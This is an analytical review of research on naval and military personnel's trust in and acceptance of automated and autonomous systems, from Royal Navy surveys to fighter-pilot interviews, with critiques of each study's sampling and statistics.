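# Operator Acceptance of Autonomous Systems in Military Service: What Studies of Naval Personnel and Other Service Members Have Found

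## What the studies mean by autonomy, trust and acceptance

Operator acceptance is the willingness of the people who work with a machine to use it, whether they say so or show it in their behavior. Researchers have studied it among sailors, pilots, soldiers and officer cadets, mostly with machines that take over some of the sensing, deciding or acting that a person used to do. It matters to armed forces because they are buying such machines in growing numbers, and crews can switch off or work around a machine they dislike, or may stop checking one they like too much.

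### The vessels and aircraft on order

Britain plans a "hybrid navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels. *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) puts £1.5 billion towards it over four years and lists four uncrewed types: the Type 91, which will carry missiles; the Type 92, an underwater sensing platform; the Type 93, an extra-large underwater vessel; and the Type 94, which will carry radar. From the early 2030s, a new crewed warship, the Common Combat Vessel, will connect and control the missile and radar vessels. The navy will buy at least six of these warships and sail them alongside 13 crewed frigates, according to the UK government's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*. General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, thinks a navy that refused the change would probably lose to one that had made it. But he also said the navy's own war games keep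 showing a need for conventional warships, though "further back", the UK Defence Journal reported.

Most of the large uncrewed vessels do not exist yet. The ministry wants the first in service by 2030. In *The Hybrid Navy and the United Kingdom's Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the American think tank FPRI doubts the wider timetable because recent British ships and the systems they depend on have arrived years late. *Uncrewed and untested*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, adds that experiments have not yet solved the practical problems of running large uncrewed vessels at sea, particularly where an enemy contests the radio spectrum.

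The Royal Navy is further along with small boats. It commissioned its 1st Autonomous Squadron at Portsmouth on 5 November 2026, as Allison reported in *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron* (2026). The squadron has around 180 people, about as many as a Type 23 frigate. They will run Rattler training vessels and Kraken K3 Scout boats around the clock in two watches.

The US Navy is buying 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels from three companies at an average of $40 million each, with the first deliveries due by the end of fiscal 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*). Australia has a $176 million programme for a smaller surface vessel, the Bluebottle, and the first hull was christened in June (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Ocius Bluebottle hull christened*). By November, Australia was preparing the Bluebottle to hunt submarines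 (Arthur, 2026, *Australia preps Bluebottle USV for submarine-hunting role*). The government had already unveiled new payloads for it and for two uncrewed underwater vehicles, Ghost Shark and Speartooth (Defence Ministers, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*).

The British plan pays for early trials of jet-powered drones that will work alongside the F-35B fighter. The Ministry of Defence expects uncrewed aircraft that fly with piloted fighters, called collaborative combat aircraft, to help with air and missile defence through the 2030s. The British Army has £220 million for armed autonomous drones to accompany its Apache attack helicopters.

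These dates matter because people who answered questionnaires about large autonomous warships before such ships arrived had to imagine them. Two sailors who gave opposite answers may have been imagining different ships.

### Automated, autonomous and uncrewed

A squadron's name is an unreliable description of what its machines do. At the Portsmouth ceremony, a control hub directed the Kraken and Rattler boats around the harbour. The boats were uncrewed, meaning that nobody was aboard, but that does not establish whether they were autonomous.

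An automated system, such as a ship's autopilot that holds a heading, carries out a fixed set of actions under conditions set in advance. An autonomous system chooses among actions in situations its designers did not fully specify. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, their review of psychological research on trust. They associate automation with repetitive tasks under static rules or human commands, and autonomy with decisions in novel and uncertain situations.

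In practice, automation and autonomy are not always easy to tell apart. A vessel that applies the written international rules for preventing collisions at sea to one approaching ship on a clear day is doing something close to automation. The same vessel among twenty fishing boats, several of which are ignoring the rules, has to choose what to do. An operator might reasonably be content with it in the first setting and not in the second, which is a problem for any survey that asks about "autonomous vessels" in general.

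The level of automation is how much of the work a machine does instead of a person. The framework that Li and colleagues summarise divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The level can differ for each function.

Suppose one of the US Navy's medium vessels meets a tanker crossing from its right at night, and the collision rules require it to give way. At a low level of automation, the software displays the radar contact, and an operator ashore judges the danger, chooses a turn and steers. With more automation, the software calculates that the ships will pass too close and recommends a turn, which the operator approves or rejects. At a higher level, the vessel turns unless the operator objects in time. At the highest level, it turns by itself and may report afterwards. The Navy's sea tests covered several of these functions.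 Harper reported that officials assessed the vessels' situational awareness and how well they navigated autonomously under the collision rules. The level of automation can differ between tasks, so a vessel that steers itself past the tanker might still need a person's order before it fires anything.

The British plan leaves much of this open. In *Hybrid Navy* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, retired commodore Steve Prest argues that the important question is who or what makes which decisions, where, when and under what circumstances, and that nowhere near enough thought has gone into it. If he is right, sailors who give an opinion of the hybrid navy are judging an arrangement that their service has not finished designing.

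### The technology acceptance model

Many studies of acceptance start from a model by Fred Davis, an American researcher on information systems. Alena Schmitz of the German Aerospace Center sets it out in a paper of 2025 on an uncrewed underwater vehicle (Schmitz, in *From Emergence to Acceptance*). It has four steps:

1. A technology has design features, such as its controls, its speed or its display. In the model these are the outside stimulus.
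2. The potential user forms two judgements about them. Perceived usefulness is how far the person believes the system will improve their performance. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they expect it to demand.
3. The two judgements shape the person's attitude towards the system.
4. The attitude influences what the person does, which is to use the system or not.

In this model, usefulness depends on both the machine and the job. Schmitz ran 21 interviews about the Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership, a civilian vehicle still in development, so her interviewees were judging something they had not operated. Arctic researchers saw great value in a vehicle that could travel alone under the ice. People in offshore energy, where existing equipment already did the work well enough, were more doubtful. Interviewees also disagreed about ease of use. Some expected to manage the vehicle with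 minimal preparation, while others doubted that they could even after training.

The best-known extension of the model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, adds social circumstances and the user's individual characteristics. Models for automated systems often include trust as well. Schmitz notes that such models usually assess acceptance after the fact, so they offer limited insight into a system that is still being designed. This limitation applies equally to most of the Royal Navy's large uncrewed vessels.

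For military readers the bigger gap is in the last step. The basic model roughly describes an office worker who looks at a new program, forms a view and then uses it or doesn't. A sailor on watch switches the system on because standing orders require it, so use reveals very little about attitude. Attitude has to show in other ways, such as how closely the sailor watches the machine, how quickly they take back control, whether they report its faults, or whether they ask for another posting. A study that counts only hours of use would miss these signs.

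The model also combines adoption and acceptance, which in a navy are decisions made by different people. Ministries and commanders decide on adoption, which means taking a system into regular use in a unit or service. Operators decide whether to accept the system, usually after someone else has bought it. Most studies ask hypothetical questions, but researchers have also tested the model with F-16 fighter pilots on equipment already in service.

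### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Much of this literature follows John Lee and Katrina See, two American engineering researchers, who define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust is unnecessary if the system's behaviour is certain or its failure would do no harm.

What operators risk when a system fails varies a good deal from job to job. A pilot whose aircraft takes over the controls could die if it makes a mistake. An operator in a control hub at Portsmouth is physically safe, but a failure puts the boat, the mission, other people at sea and perhaps the operator's career at risk. When both tick "I trust the system" on a five-point scale, it is far from clear that they mean the same thing.

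Lee and See call trust an "attitude", which separates it from acceptance and reliance, two things that everyday speech confuses with it. Acceptance is willingness to use the system. Reliance is what the person then does, such as using it, following its advice or leaving it switched off. Suppose a navy diver gets an uncrewed vehicle that searches for mines. The diver thinks it misses too many (low trust) but still wants it, because the alternative is to swim into the minefield (high acceptance). On a long night with hundreds of sonar images to review, the diver approves most of the vehicle's classifications without a second look (high reliance). Conversely, a pilot may trust a system completely but never use it because the rules of the operation forbid it.

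Li and colleagues sort the methods of measuring trust into self-reports, behavioural measures and physiological signals such as skin conductance. The behavioural measures all assume that people who trust a system will follow its advice more, supervise it less and hand more decisions to it. That seems reasonable for volunteers in a laboratory, but in a military unit, an order or fatigue can produce the same behaviour in someone who doesn't trust the system.

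### Why more acceptance is not always better

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Too little trust can lead to disuse, the refusal to use a system that would have helped. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than a person's, can cause disuse. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, which means depending on a system beyond its competence. The best-known form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this bias in officers and cadets.

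Suppose that sonar software classifies 95 of 100 contacts correctly in deep water but only 60 of 100 in shallow water, where echoes from the seabed cause errors. A trained operator working alone classifies 80 of 100 correctly in either place.

| What the operator does | Deep water, correct of 100 | Shallow water, correct of 100 | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software every time | 95 | 60 | 155 |
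| Ignores the software every time | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Follows it in deep water only | 95 | 80 | 175 |

An operator who always follows the software would score highest on a survey of acceptance but do the job worst, slightly behind a colleague who never used it. With different numbers, never using the software would be the worse mistake. In general, an acceptance score cannot be used to measure success without knowing how good the system is and where it performs badly.

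The third operator also knows that the software works less well in shallow water, which the other two may not know. That knowledge has to come from training, experience or the system's transparency, meaning how well it shows its operator what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It can also go out of date. Prest wants a fleet whose technology evolves continually, and after each software update, an operator relying on experience with the earlier version may step in too often or not often enough.

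### Who took part, and what kind of evidence they gave

Current operators can report from experience on a system's false alarms, its awkward controls and what they do when it fails. The people of the 1st Autonomous Squadron will soon be able to do this for small uncrewed boats. But reports from current operators are prone to selection bias, because some of them probably volunteered and those who disliked the system most may have left.

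Prospective operators are people who might have to use a system later, such as a frigate sailor whose next ship could be a Common Combat Vessel or, on the civilian side, Schmitz's interviewees. They know the job and its dangers well but hardly know the machine, so they can better judge whether a task suits a machine than whether a particular machine is trustworthy.

Commanders decide whether to send a system on a mission and answer for the result, but they may never operate it themselves. A commander can accept a system that its operators strongly dislike, or hold back one they like because nobody has settled who is to blame if it sinks a fishing boat. Cadets, who are training to become officers, are convenient for experiments because researchers can reach them in large numbers at academies. Most have little or no experience of operations, so applying their results to a ship's captain requires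 further justification.

The methods differ just as much. Questionnaires reach many people but record their answers at one moment, while trust changes with each success and failure of the machine. Interviews provide reasons, but from few people. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly varies one detail of a written scenario, such as whether a human or a machine picks the target. This can show that the detail changed people's answers, but the scenario is still hypothetical. Laboratory tasks record behaviour under controlled conditions, with little at stake for the participant. Field studies and exercises are closer to service conditions but less controlled. Accident investigations show reliance in cases where it had real consequences, but they begin only after something has gone wrong, and nobody records how often other crews relied on the same system in the same way without an accident.

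## Questionnaires and interviews with naval personnel

Barrett-Pink, Alison and colleagues (2019), in *On the Bridges*, asked serving members of the Royal Navy about the automated systems they had, where more automation would help them most, and how the navy consulted them about new equipment. Forty-six people completed the questionnaire at the Maritime Warfare School. Their answers are at least seven years old and concern automated systems in general. None of the respondents had served in the 1st Autonomous Squadron or with the large uncrewed vessels now planned, because neither existed yet.

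The 46 respondents wrote 5,125 words in total, about 111 each. The researchers used thematic analysis, in which an analyst labels each passage by subject, groups similar labels into themes, and rereads the answers to check that the themes fit. The method involves a good deal of judgement. If one sailor complained of typing the same radar contact into two consoles and another of needing an extra person on watch, one analyst might file both complaints under workload, while another might file the second under crew numbers. The answers were short enough, though, for an analyst to read them all several times.

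The sailors understood that the navy needs automated systems to maintain its capability in increasingly complex environments, and that it will need them more as threats become more sophisticated. But they said the navy's procedures for consulting its people and buying equipment often lead to automated systems that are not fit for purpose when they are released.

In terms of the technology acceptance model, these sailors considered automation useful in general but doubted the usefulness of particular products. A survey with only a general question about whether they accepted automation would probably have shown that they did and missed these doubts.

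### From weak consultation to extra work

Barrett-Pink and colleagues trace the problem to the early stages of procurement, when designers and serving personnel communicate too little for the designers to learn enough about the job. The system then arrives unfit for that job, and its operators' workload rises because they also have to make up for its faults. They use the system less appropriately than they should, and the navy spends more money on it.

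In a hypothetical case, designers test a collision-warning program on traffic in the open sea without asking a navigator about the approaches to Portsmouth, where ferries and yachts pass close by all day. On the first trip out of harbour, the program raises an alarm every minute or so. The officer of the watch has to acknowledge each alarm while keeping an eye on the yachts. By the end of the week the bridge team has turned the volume down, though the ship's equipment list still shows the system as working. Badly designed equipment can also be dangerous. Confusion over touch-screen steering controls preceded the destroyer USS John S. McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017.

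If this explanation is right, a campaign to raise sailors' trust would be a mistake, because the officers who turned the volume down had judged the program correctly, at least for harbour work. Training them to leave it on would add noise to the bridge without making it safer.

Sailors can report more reliably on the last steps of this process than on the first. They know how much work a system gave them and whether anybody asked for their opinion. They generally can't tell whether the designers consulted another crew, whether the ministry removed a feature to save money, or whether the requirement changed between contract and delivery. Any of these could produce an unfit system, and better consultation would fix only some of them. Barrett-Pink and colleagues recommend more collaboration between designers and serving personnel, but say only that it may prevent the release of unfit systems.

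A stronger test would compare similar systems developed with and without operators' involvement, and measure workload and use in the first months at sea. Questionnaires given afterwards can't replace that comparison. In later British research, McCabe (2024), in *Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust*, applied user-centred design, which builds a system around its users' needs, to automated sonar.

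### What 46 answers can establish

A sailor's description of a system that added to the work of a watch is decent evidence that the navy has such systems, but almost no evidence of how many there are.

If 23 of the 46, or 50%, had criticised procurement, and the researchers had drawn the 46 at random from the whole navy, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46), or about 14 percentage points either way. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 36%, a clear minority, to 64%, a clear majority.

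The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger than the sample size alone suggests. The questionnaire reached only people who were at one school and willing to fill it in, which excluded sailors who were at sea at the time. People with a grievance about a console had more reason to write a long answer, but people ashore on a course may have partly forgotten the worst of their equipment. It is hard to know which effect is bigger. A larger sample from the same school would not help, because it would be selected in the same way.

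Counting how many people raise a topic in answer to an open question shows what came to their minds, but it is a poor guide to what they would say if asked about the topic directly. If 15 people mention workload, some of the other 31 may also think it is a problem but have used their 111 words on something else.

Small samples are much more useful for finding out which opinions exist than for measuring how common they are. If one sailor in ten holds a certain view, the chance that a random group of 46 includes nobody who holds it is less than 1% (0.9 to the power of 46). For a view held by one in twenty, the chance is about 9%. These figures assume that everyone who holds the view writes it down, so the real risk of missing a view is higher.

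A procurement office could therefore use the study as a list of faults to look for in its own programmes, but the study is not evidence that most sailors think the navy buys equipment badly. Showing that would require asking a random sample of sailors directly, and a sample of about 385 would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points.

### Submariners and their teammates

Megan Field, a doctoral student at the University of Birmingham, studied military culture rather than procurement. For *Trust in Automation* (Field, 2019), she held interviews and focus groups with 20 military participants and seven civilians. The military participants were nine submariners, five members of the surface navy, four soldiers and two members of the Royal Air Force. They had volunteered, most were men, and they had served for between seven and 36 years. Some had probably left the forces, since the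 study's slides (BAE Systems, *Trust in Automation*, 2019) mention attitudes that persisted into civilian jobs. The interviews most likely took place in 2018 or 2019, because an earlier outline of the project (Field, *Trust in Automation*, 2018) describes them as planned.

BAE Systems, which builds the Royal Navy's submarines, sponsored the research together with EPSRC, a British public funding body. The conference paper includes a biography of Paul Bass, who served in the navy's submarine service for 33 years before joining BAE's submarine business. BAE has an interest in crews accepting its automation, and the slides say the research aimed to ease the way for more automation in submarine command centres. Field states that the opinions are her own, and the participants' comments about machines were not all favourable.

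Field asked the participants what they thought of automation, what changes they expected as it increased, how they would describe trust, how their teammates felt, and what good or bad effects they foresaw. She adapted the questions to each person's experience and sometimes used an uncomfortable silence to draw out more. Participants talked about whatever automation they knew or could imagine, so the study can't show how crews regard any specific piece of submarine equipment.

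The most persistent theme was independence. Participants felt that automation restricted their freedom to act for themselves, especially when it took over or shared a human teammate's task. Field found this theme easier to detect among the submariners, who also described more clearly and confidently how their subculture differed from the other services. One participant told her, "Submarines change, but submariners don't." The submariners also distinguished in more detail between trusting a system, relying on it and merely complying with it.

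Field had expected a difference like this. In her 2018 outline, she described submarine life as isolated and restricted for long periods, and suggested that crews place more weight on kinship and trust between people than on "automated teammates" such as decision-making software. That is a reasonable explanation, but an interviewer who expects a difference may ask more about it. There were also nine submariners and only two airmen, so submariners had more opportunities to say something notable. The reported difference is also only in how people talked. Finding out whether submariners use automation differently from the crew of a frigate would require observation on board.

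Submariners already depend on machinery for the air they breathe, whether or not they would call that trust. One participant remarked that most people never have to think about the oxygen level around them. This may be why the submariners had more to say about the difference between trust and reliance.

Some participants questioned whether people are right to trust humans more than machines. One pointed out that teammates fall asleep, miss things and arrive tired after a night out, yet people trust them more than they trust a logical machine. Another imagined a fully automated control room with a few people added "just in case", and complained that everybody would feel reassured without any evidence that those people understood the system or could repair it. This is a good point, but it supports training the people in the room at least as much as removing them, because a competent person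 may notice a failure that the system's own sensors miss.

In the interviews, Field also found more mistrust of technology that blurs the boundary between people and robots, such as a satellite navigation device that speaks its directions instead of displaying them. This could matter for command centres, because a 2018 Ministry of Defence paper proposed AI avatars and similar human-like interfaces. The evidence is thin, but it would be fairly easy to test the effect by giving two groups of sonar operators the same advice, one by voice and one as text, and seeing which group used it better.

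Participants disagreed about whether military life makes people readier to trust new technology. Some believed that military training leads people to trust according to command responsibility. Others thought that bad experiences and a strict hierarchy made them slower to adapt. Field noticed a gap between what people said about technology and the attitudes that seemed to underlie their answers. She also doubted that trust was a suitable measure of acceptance. Researchers usually define trust as a positive expectation, but her participants kept explaining it with stories of things going wrong.

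These last observations depend heavily on interpretation. Field assumed that interviewer and participant produce the data together, so another interviewer might well have heard something different. She also suggests that operators can hold an "unconscious bias" against technology, formed by their surroundings and colleagues. The Royal Navy questionnaire offers a simpler explanation for some of this resistance, which is that the sailors remembered using unfit systems. Field's list of causes includes bad experience and inadequate training, so the two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. She later completed the research as a doctoral thesis, *The facilitation of trust in automation* (2020).

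In *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game*, de Rosa and Strode (2022), of NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, tried using a game to study trust. They argue that trust is one of the main conditions for navies to adopt uncrewed systems in the short term, and that some operations still lack the doctrine to use them. A game can require players to commit to a decision, which brings it a little closer to actual reliance than an interview, although no real vessel is at risk.

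### A model of distrust

In September 2019, Adesanya and Shivashankar, two students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, asked whether distrust could explain why the American military was slow to adopt autonomous uncrewed surface vessels. They used mathematical modelling in *Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, whereas other researchers have interviewed officers at the same school.

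The researchers started from an existing model of trust and added components that might affect adoption in the military. These included a system's robustness and understandability, other people's opinions, policies and regulations, risk to the force, time pressure, war, the time between wars, and catastrophic failure. They then used two kinds of model, S-curves and smoothing.

An S-curve describes a technology that spreads slowly among its first users, quickly once others follow, and slowly again when few potential users remain. A standard version is A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where A is the share of units that have adopted the technology at time t, K is the highest share it will reach, r is the speed of the spread, and t₀ is the date when it reaches half of K. Distrust could lower r, which would slow the spread but leave the final level unchanged, or it could lower K, which would be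 more serious for a navy that has already ordered the vessels.

Smoothing describes how an opinion shifts with each new experience without changing completely. In a simple form, new trust equals old trust plus a fraction of the difference between the latest experience and old trust. If trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5, and the fraction is 0.2, a successful mission, scored as 1, raises trust to 0.6. A failure after that, scored as 0, lowers it to 0.48. Trust ends slightly below where it began because it was 0.6 away from the failure score but only 0.5 away from the success score. A modeller might reasonably use a larger fraction for a catastrophic failure.

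Adesanya and Shivashankar conclude that the components of trust can be quantified as positive or negative, and that understandability is related to adoption. They recommend that the military build trust into design and acquisition, and expect this to make adoption more likely. Barrett-Pink and colleagues give similar advice, but Adesanya and Shivashankar do not add further evidence from operators, because the relationships in their model follow from its assumptions. Those assumptions still need to be checked against how sailors behave.

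Low adoption also does not necessarily mean that operators distrust autonomous systems, since operators do not decide whether to adopt them. A navy may have few uncrewed vessels because they are expensive, unreliable or not yet built.

### Civilian bridge officers

Researchers have surveyed far more people in civilian shipping. Aalberg (2026), in *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, combined a survey of 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships with observations and interviews about highly automated car ferries. The ferry officers generally trusted their automation and treated it as an extension of their tools. They came to trust it when it behaved in line with good seamanship. The survey also asked about future vessels, and the respondents most committed to their profession were particularly mistrustful of those vessels' safety.

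Half of the officers surveyed (1,009) answered an open question. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed the answers with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and identified 12 topics. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) gives examples. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres if it failed to take the bad-weather route that other ships use. Others asked who would maintain the equipment or evacuate the passengers, and what the ship would do in a total power failure. Several wanted backup systems and a way to take manual control. Aalberg was surprised by the number of officers who worried most about losing their own skills. The officers answered before autumn 2026, when autonomous ferries were due to start on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing.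 By contrast, the 31 seafarers Aalberg interviewed on board highly automated ferries were talking about systems already installed, Norwegian SciTech News reported.

Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence funded a smaller survey from Antwerp. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed nautical students and working seafarers between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of two traffic situations, one simple and one crowded. They first decided what to do by themselves, then saw the recommendation of a "maritime assistant" and the importance it had given to speed and rudder. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and all of them were correct.

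The participants were mildly favourable towards the assistant. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed with statements that it was unreliable or deceptive, but gave a neutral 3 to statements that expressed positive trust. Their trust was almost the same in the simple and the crowded situation. They mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, but this is weak evidence that they judged independently, because their own decisions had largely been right already and the assistant gave them no reason to change. The survey also could not test whether they would catch a mistake, because the assistant never made one. Age and sea experience made no statistically significant difference to trust, but with 66 people split into five age groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

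In written comments, participants said the assistant could save time and give young officers confidence. They also feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves, and that faulty sensors, jamming or false satellite positions would lead to bad advice.

Norwegian ferry officers trusted automation already in service, while Royal Navy respondents said that their new systems often arrived unfit. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the ferry officers had adapted both the technology and their own routines through use, whereas the naval complaint concerned systems at the time of release. Ferry crews also repeat a short crossing many times a day, which gives them plenty of practice with the same equipment in the same waters, and a warship's crew may have much less. Other civilian concerns are more serious for navies. Merchant officers worry that jamming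 might occur on a voyage, but naval officers have to assume that an enemy will try it. The Norwegian officers also asked who would evacuate the passengers, and navies face the similar question of who would fight a fire on a warship with a reduced crew.

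## Interviews with US officers and fighter pilots about autonomous systems

A team from the University of Alabama in Huntsville was preparing to interview students at the Naval Postgraduate School about what would make them accept an autonomous system while Adesanya and Shivashankar were modelling distrust there. A few years earlier, Air Force researchers had asked 166 fighter pilots a similar question. The pilots discussed two particular machines that their squadrons did not have, while the students talked about autonomous systems in general.

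### The Monterey interviews

Van Bossuyt, Mesmer and Weger (2019) outlined the project in *Autonomous systems adoption challenges and requirements management solutions*. They wanted to identify the attitudes that hold back adoption and describe them in a form that engineers could use when writing requirements for a new system. They planned to question students, other service members, defence engineers and contractors, but the interviews they later published were with 47 active-duty students. The interviews probably took place between September 2019, when the grant began according to Weger's list of grants and publications, and 2020, when the university announced results.

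The school teaches mainly officers with some years of service. They know military work far better than cadets do, but a sample of them includes hardly any of the enlisted sailors and soldiers who would operate much of the equipment. This matters because the University of Alabama in Huntsville's announcement, *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, cites the difficulties enlisted personnel have with autonomous systems to explain why the findings are important.

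The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers worked from a common set of questions but could follow up on interesting answers. Most questions were open and asked for opinions of autonomous systems. The team transcribed every interview and labelled passages by subject, as in the Royal Navy study. The researchers also searched earlier work on technology acceptance for likely factors and identified system effectiveness, transparency, task risk, and mental workload.

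Here too, labelling the remarks takes judgement. If an officer says, "I'd need to see why it turned left without digging through six menus," a researcher could code the remark as transparency or as ease of use. With a few dozen remarks like this one, how the factors rank depends partly on the coding rules.

### Two answers from the same interviews

According to the 2020 announcement, transparency, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use all contribute to acceptance, and transparency matters most. Lisa Matsuyama, the graduate student who led that paper, reasoned that operators' views of a system's usefulness and ease of use can change a great deal once they understand the system and why they are using it. As an example of ease of use, she gave an Xbox-style controller, which many operators would already know how to hold.

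Three years later, *Insight into User Acceptance and Adoption of Autonomous Systems in Mission Critical Environments* (Weger, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2023) also reported on 47 interviews. It found that ease of use and system reliability were significant factors regardless of the level of automation. This main finding does not include transparency, and reliability was not among the three factors in the announcement.

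The most likely reason is that the announcement ranks the factors by importance, whereas the article picks out those that matter at every level of automation. A factor can rank first and still not matter at every level. As an invented example, suppose the interviewers ask all 47 students about a system that only gives advice and another that acts alone. Transparency comes up in 18 answers about the first system and 40 about the second, and ease of use in 27 and 26. Transparency has more mentions in total, 58 to 53, but its importance depends heavily on the level of automation, while that of ease of use does not. This pattern is plausible because people have more need of an explanation from a machine that acts without their approval.

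A change in the categories could also have contributed. Weger's list shows that the team published a conference paper in 2021, with Matsuyama as first author, before the 2023 journal article. Between the two, the researchers may have recoded some answers or split a broad category such as effectiveness, making reliability a separate factor. Outsiders can't easily check this because the project's military sponsors must review each request for the data before it is released.

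The announcement suggests that an engineer with a limited budget should spend the next million dollars on a display that explains the machine's decisions, while the article suggests spending it on simpler controls and fewer breakdowns. Neither ranking seems solid enough to decide that. The interviews support only the narrower claim that officers bring up all of these factors when asked what would make them accept an autonomous system. To find out which matters most, researchers would have to vary the factors separately and watch what people do.

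### Did the branches of the military agree?

The announcement's weakest claim is Matsuyama's statement that participants across all branches agreed on what was most important. The team ran a chi-square test of independence and found no significant difference between the branches in the factors they considered essential, but the test can't show that they agreed.

A chi-square test of independence starts from the assumption that branch makes no difference, and calculates how many people in each branch would then name a given factor. It compares these expected numbers with the real ones. For every cell of the table, the researcher squares the gap between the observed and expected number and divides by the expected number, and the sum is the test statistic:

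χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

A large value means that the branches differ by more than chance would normally produce. If the value is small, chance could have produced the differences, but the branches may still differ.

Here is an invented example with 47 people, in which each of them either names transparency as essential or does not.

| Branch | Interviewed | Named transparency | Share | Expected number if branch made no difference |
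|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 24 | 12 | 50% | 11.7 |
| Army | 9 | 6 | 67% | 4.4 |
| Marine Corps | 8 | 3 | 38% | 3.9 |
| Air Force | 6 | 2 | 33% | 2.9 |

Soldiers named transparency twice as often as airmen, but the differences among the four branches are not statistically significant. The chi-square statistic, which also counts those who did not name transparency, is about 2.1, and it would have to exceed 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between the Army and the Air Force is 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 49 points either way, so the data are compatible with complete agreement and also with a very large difference.

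Even if the branches were merged into two groups of 24 and 23 people, with true shares of 70% and 40%, the test would still miss the difference nearly half the time.

The test is also unreliable with numbers this small. By a common rule of thumb, most cells should have an expected count of at least five, but six of the eight cells in the example fall short. Adding more factors would lower the expected counts further, because the same 47 people would be divided among more cells. The test also requires the answers to be independent of one another, and they would not be if an officer could name several factors.

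To show agreement, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 15 percentage points, and then show that the real difference was smaller. That takes hundreds of people in each branch. The same caution may apply to the finding that ease of use and reliability matter "independent of the level of automation", if that finding also rests on a test that found no difference.

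Agreement among the branches would be a little surprising, since submariners, helicopter pilots and infantry officers do very different work. The university's examples of autonomous systems are self-driving cars, learning thermostats and home assistants. People may well agree that a system should be reliable and easy to use when the question doesn't specify the system.

### Two future machines and 166 pilots

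The Air Force interviews avoided that problem by describing the machines. The researchers visited nine F-16 units, four of them outside the continental United States, and two F-22 units. They interviewed 131 operational F-16 pilots, who averaged 836 flight hours, and 35 operational F-22 pilots, who averaged 372. The interviews were part of a larger programme on trust in automatic ground collision avoidance. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Air Force Research Laboratory) (Lyons, 2021) dates the programme to 2015–2018. Its second year included 131 interviews, the same number as the F-16 pilots here, so most of these answers probably date from around 2016.

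Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes. The pilots first answered questions about ground collision avoidance. They then read short descriptions of two systems and said what they thought would be the biggest barrier to trusting each one. Many had more than one concern, and the researchers allowed several answers.

One of the two was the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which had already been flight-tested. It predicts the paths of nearby aircraft, whether or not they carry the same system and share data with it. If it predicts a collision, it takes over the controls and steers away. The other, an autonomous wingman, was still a concept. It would be a robotic aircraft that flies itself and carries out general orders from the human flight lead.

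| | Main barriers for air collision avoidance | Main barriers for the autonomous wingman |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilots | Reliability, data connections between aircraft, interference | Added workload, reliability, no human decision-maker |
| F-22 pilots | Interference, a tactical disadvantage in combat | Added workload, no human decision-maker, ability to adapt |

The two groups gave broadly similar answers, but with only 35 F-22 pilots, small differences between the columns of concerns mean little. Each group had different concerns about one machine than about the other, which is more informative.

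### Why the two machines raised different worries

Air collision avoidance has one function, activates without pilot input, and adds no work in normal flight. It can fail to act when it should or act when it shouldn't, and pilots had many reasons to fear the second. Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to one another in formation, in practice dogfights, and when one pilot checks another's aircraft for battle damage. Software that only predicts paths can have trouble distinguishing a deliberate approach from the start of an accident. Some pilots also feared that an automatic escape from one aircraft in a close formation would steer them into another.

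More accurate software alone can't solve this problem, because part of it is timing. Two fighters flying head-on at 450 knots each close at about 460 metres per second, so when they are one kilometre apart they have a little over two seconds left. A system that takes over early will prevent more collisions but spoil more intended manoeuvres. If it waits until no pilot could still avoid the crash, it will interfere less, but a small error in the other aircraft's position becomes much more dangerous. The pilots saw the value of such a last-ditch manoeuvre, provided that it was highly reliable and rarely interfered.

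The wingman would act as the pilot's subordinate rather than take control of anyone's aircraft. The pilots' top concern was having to give it orders and keep track of it while also flying, talking on the radio and fighting. They also questioned its judgement, because it would have to choose among many possible actions. They worried that with no human in its cockpit it would make the wrong decision in a hard situation or fail to cope with something new, and that it was unclear who would be accountable. Some raised hacking or feared that the wingman would fly into them.

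Collision avoidance briefly takes some control away from a pilot, whereas the wingman gives a pilot authority over a second aircraft, and responsibility for it, without direct control of what it does. The German underwater mothership studied by Schmitz and Braun (2025) is closer to the wingman. They describe autonomy as a transfer of control from operators to the vehicle, with trust as a precondition for accepting it. Under the Arctic ice, though, the operator may be unable to reach the vehicle for long periods, while the flight lead has to attend to the wingman during a fight.

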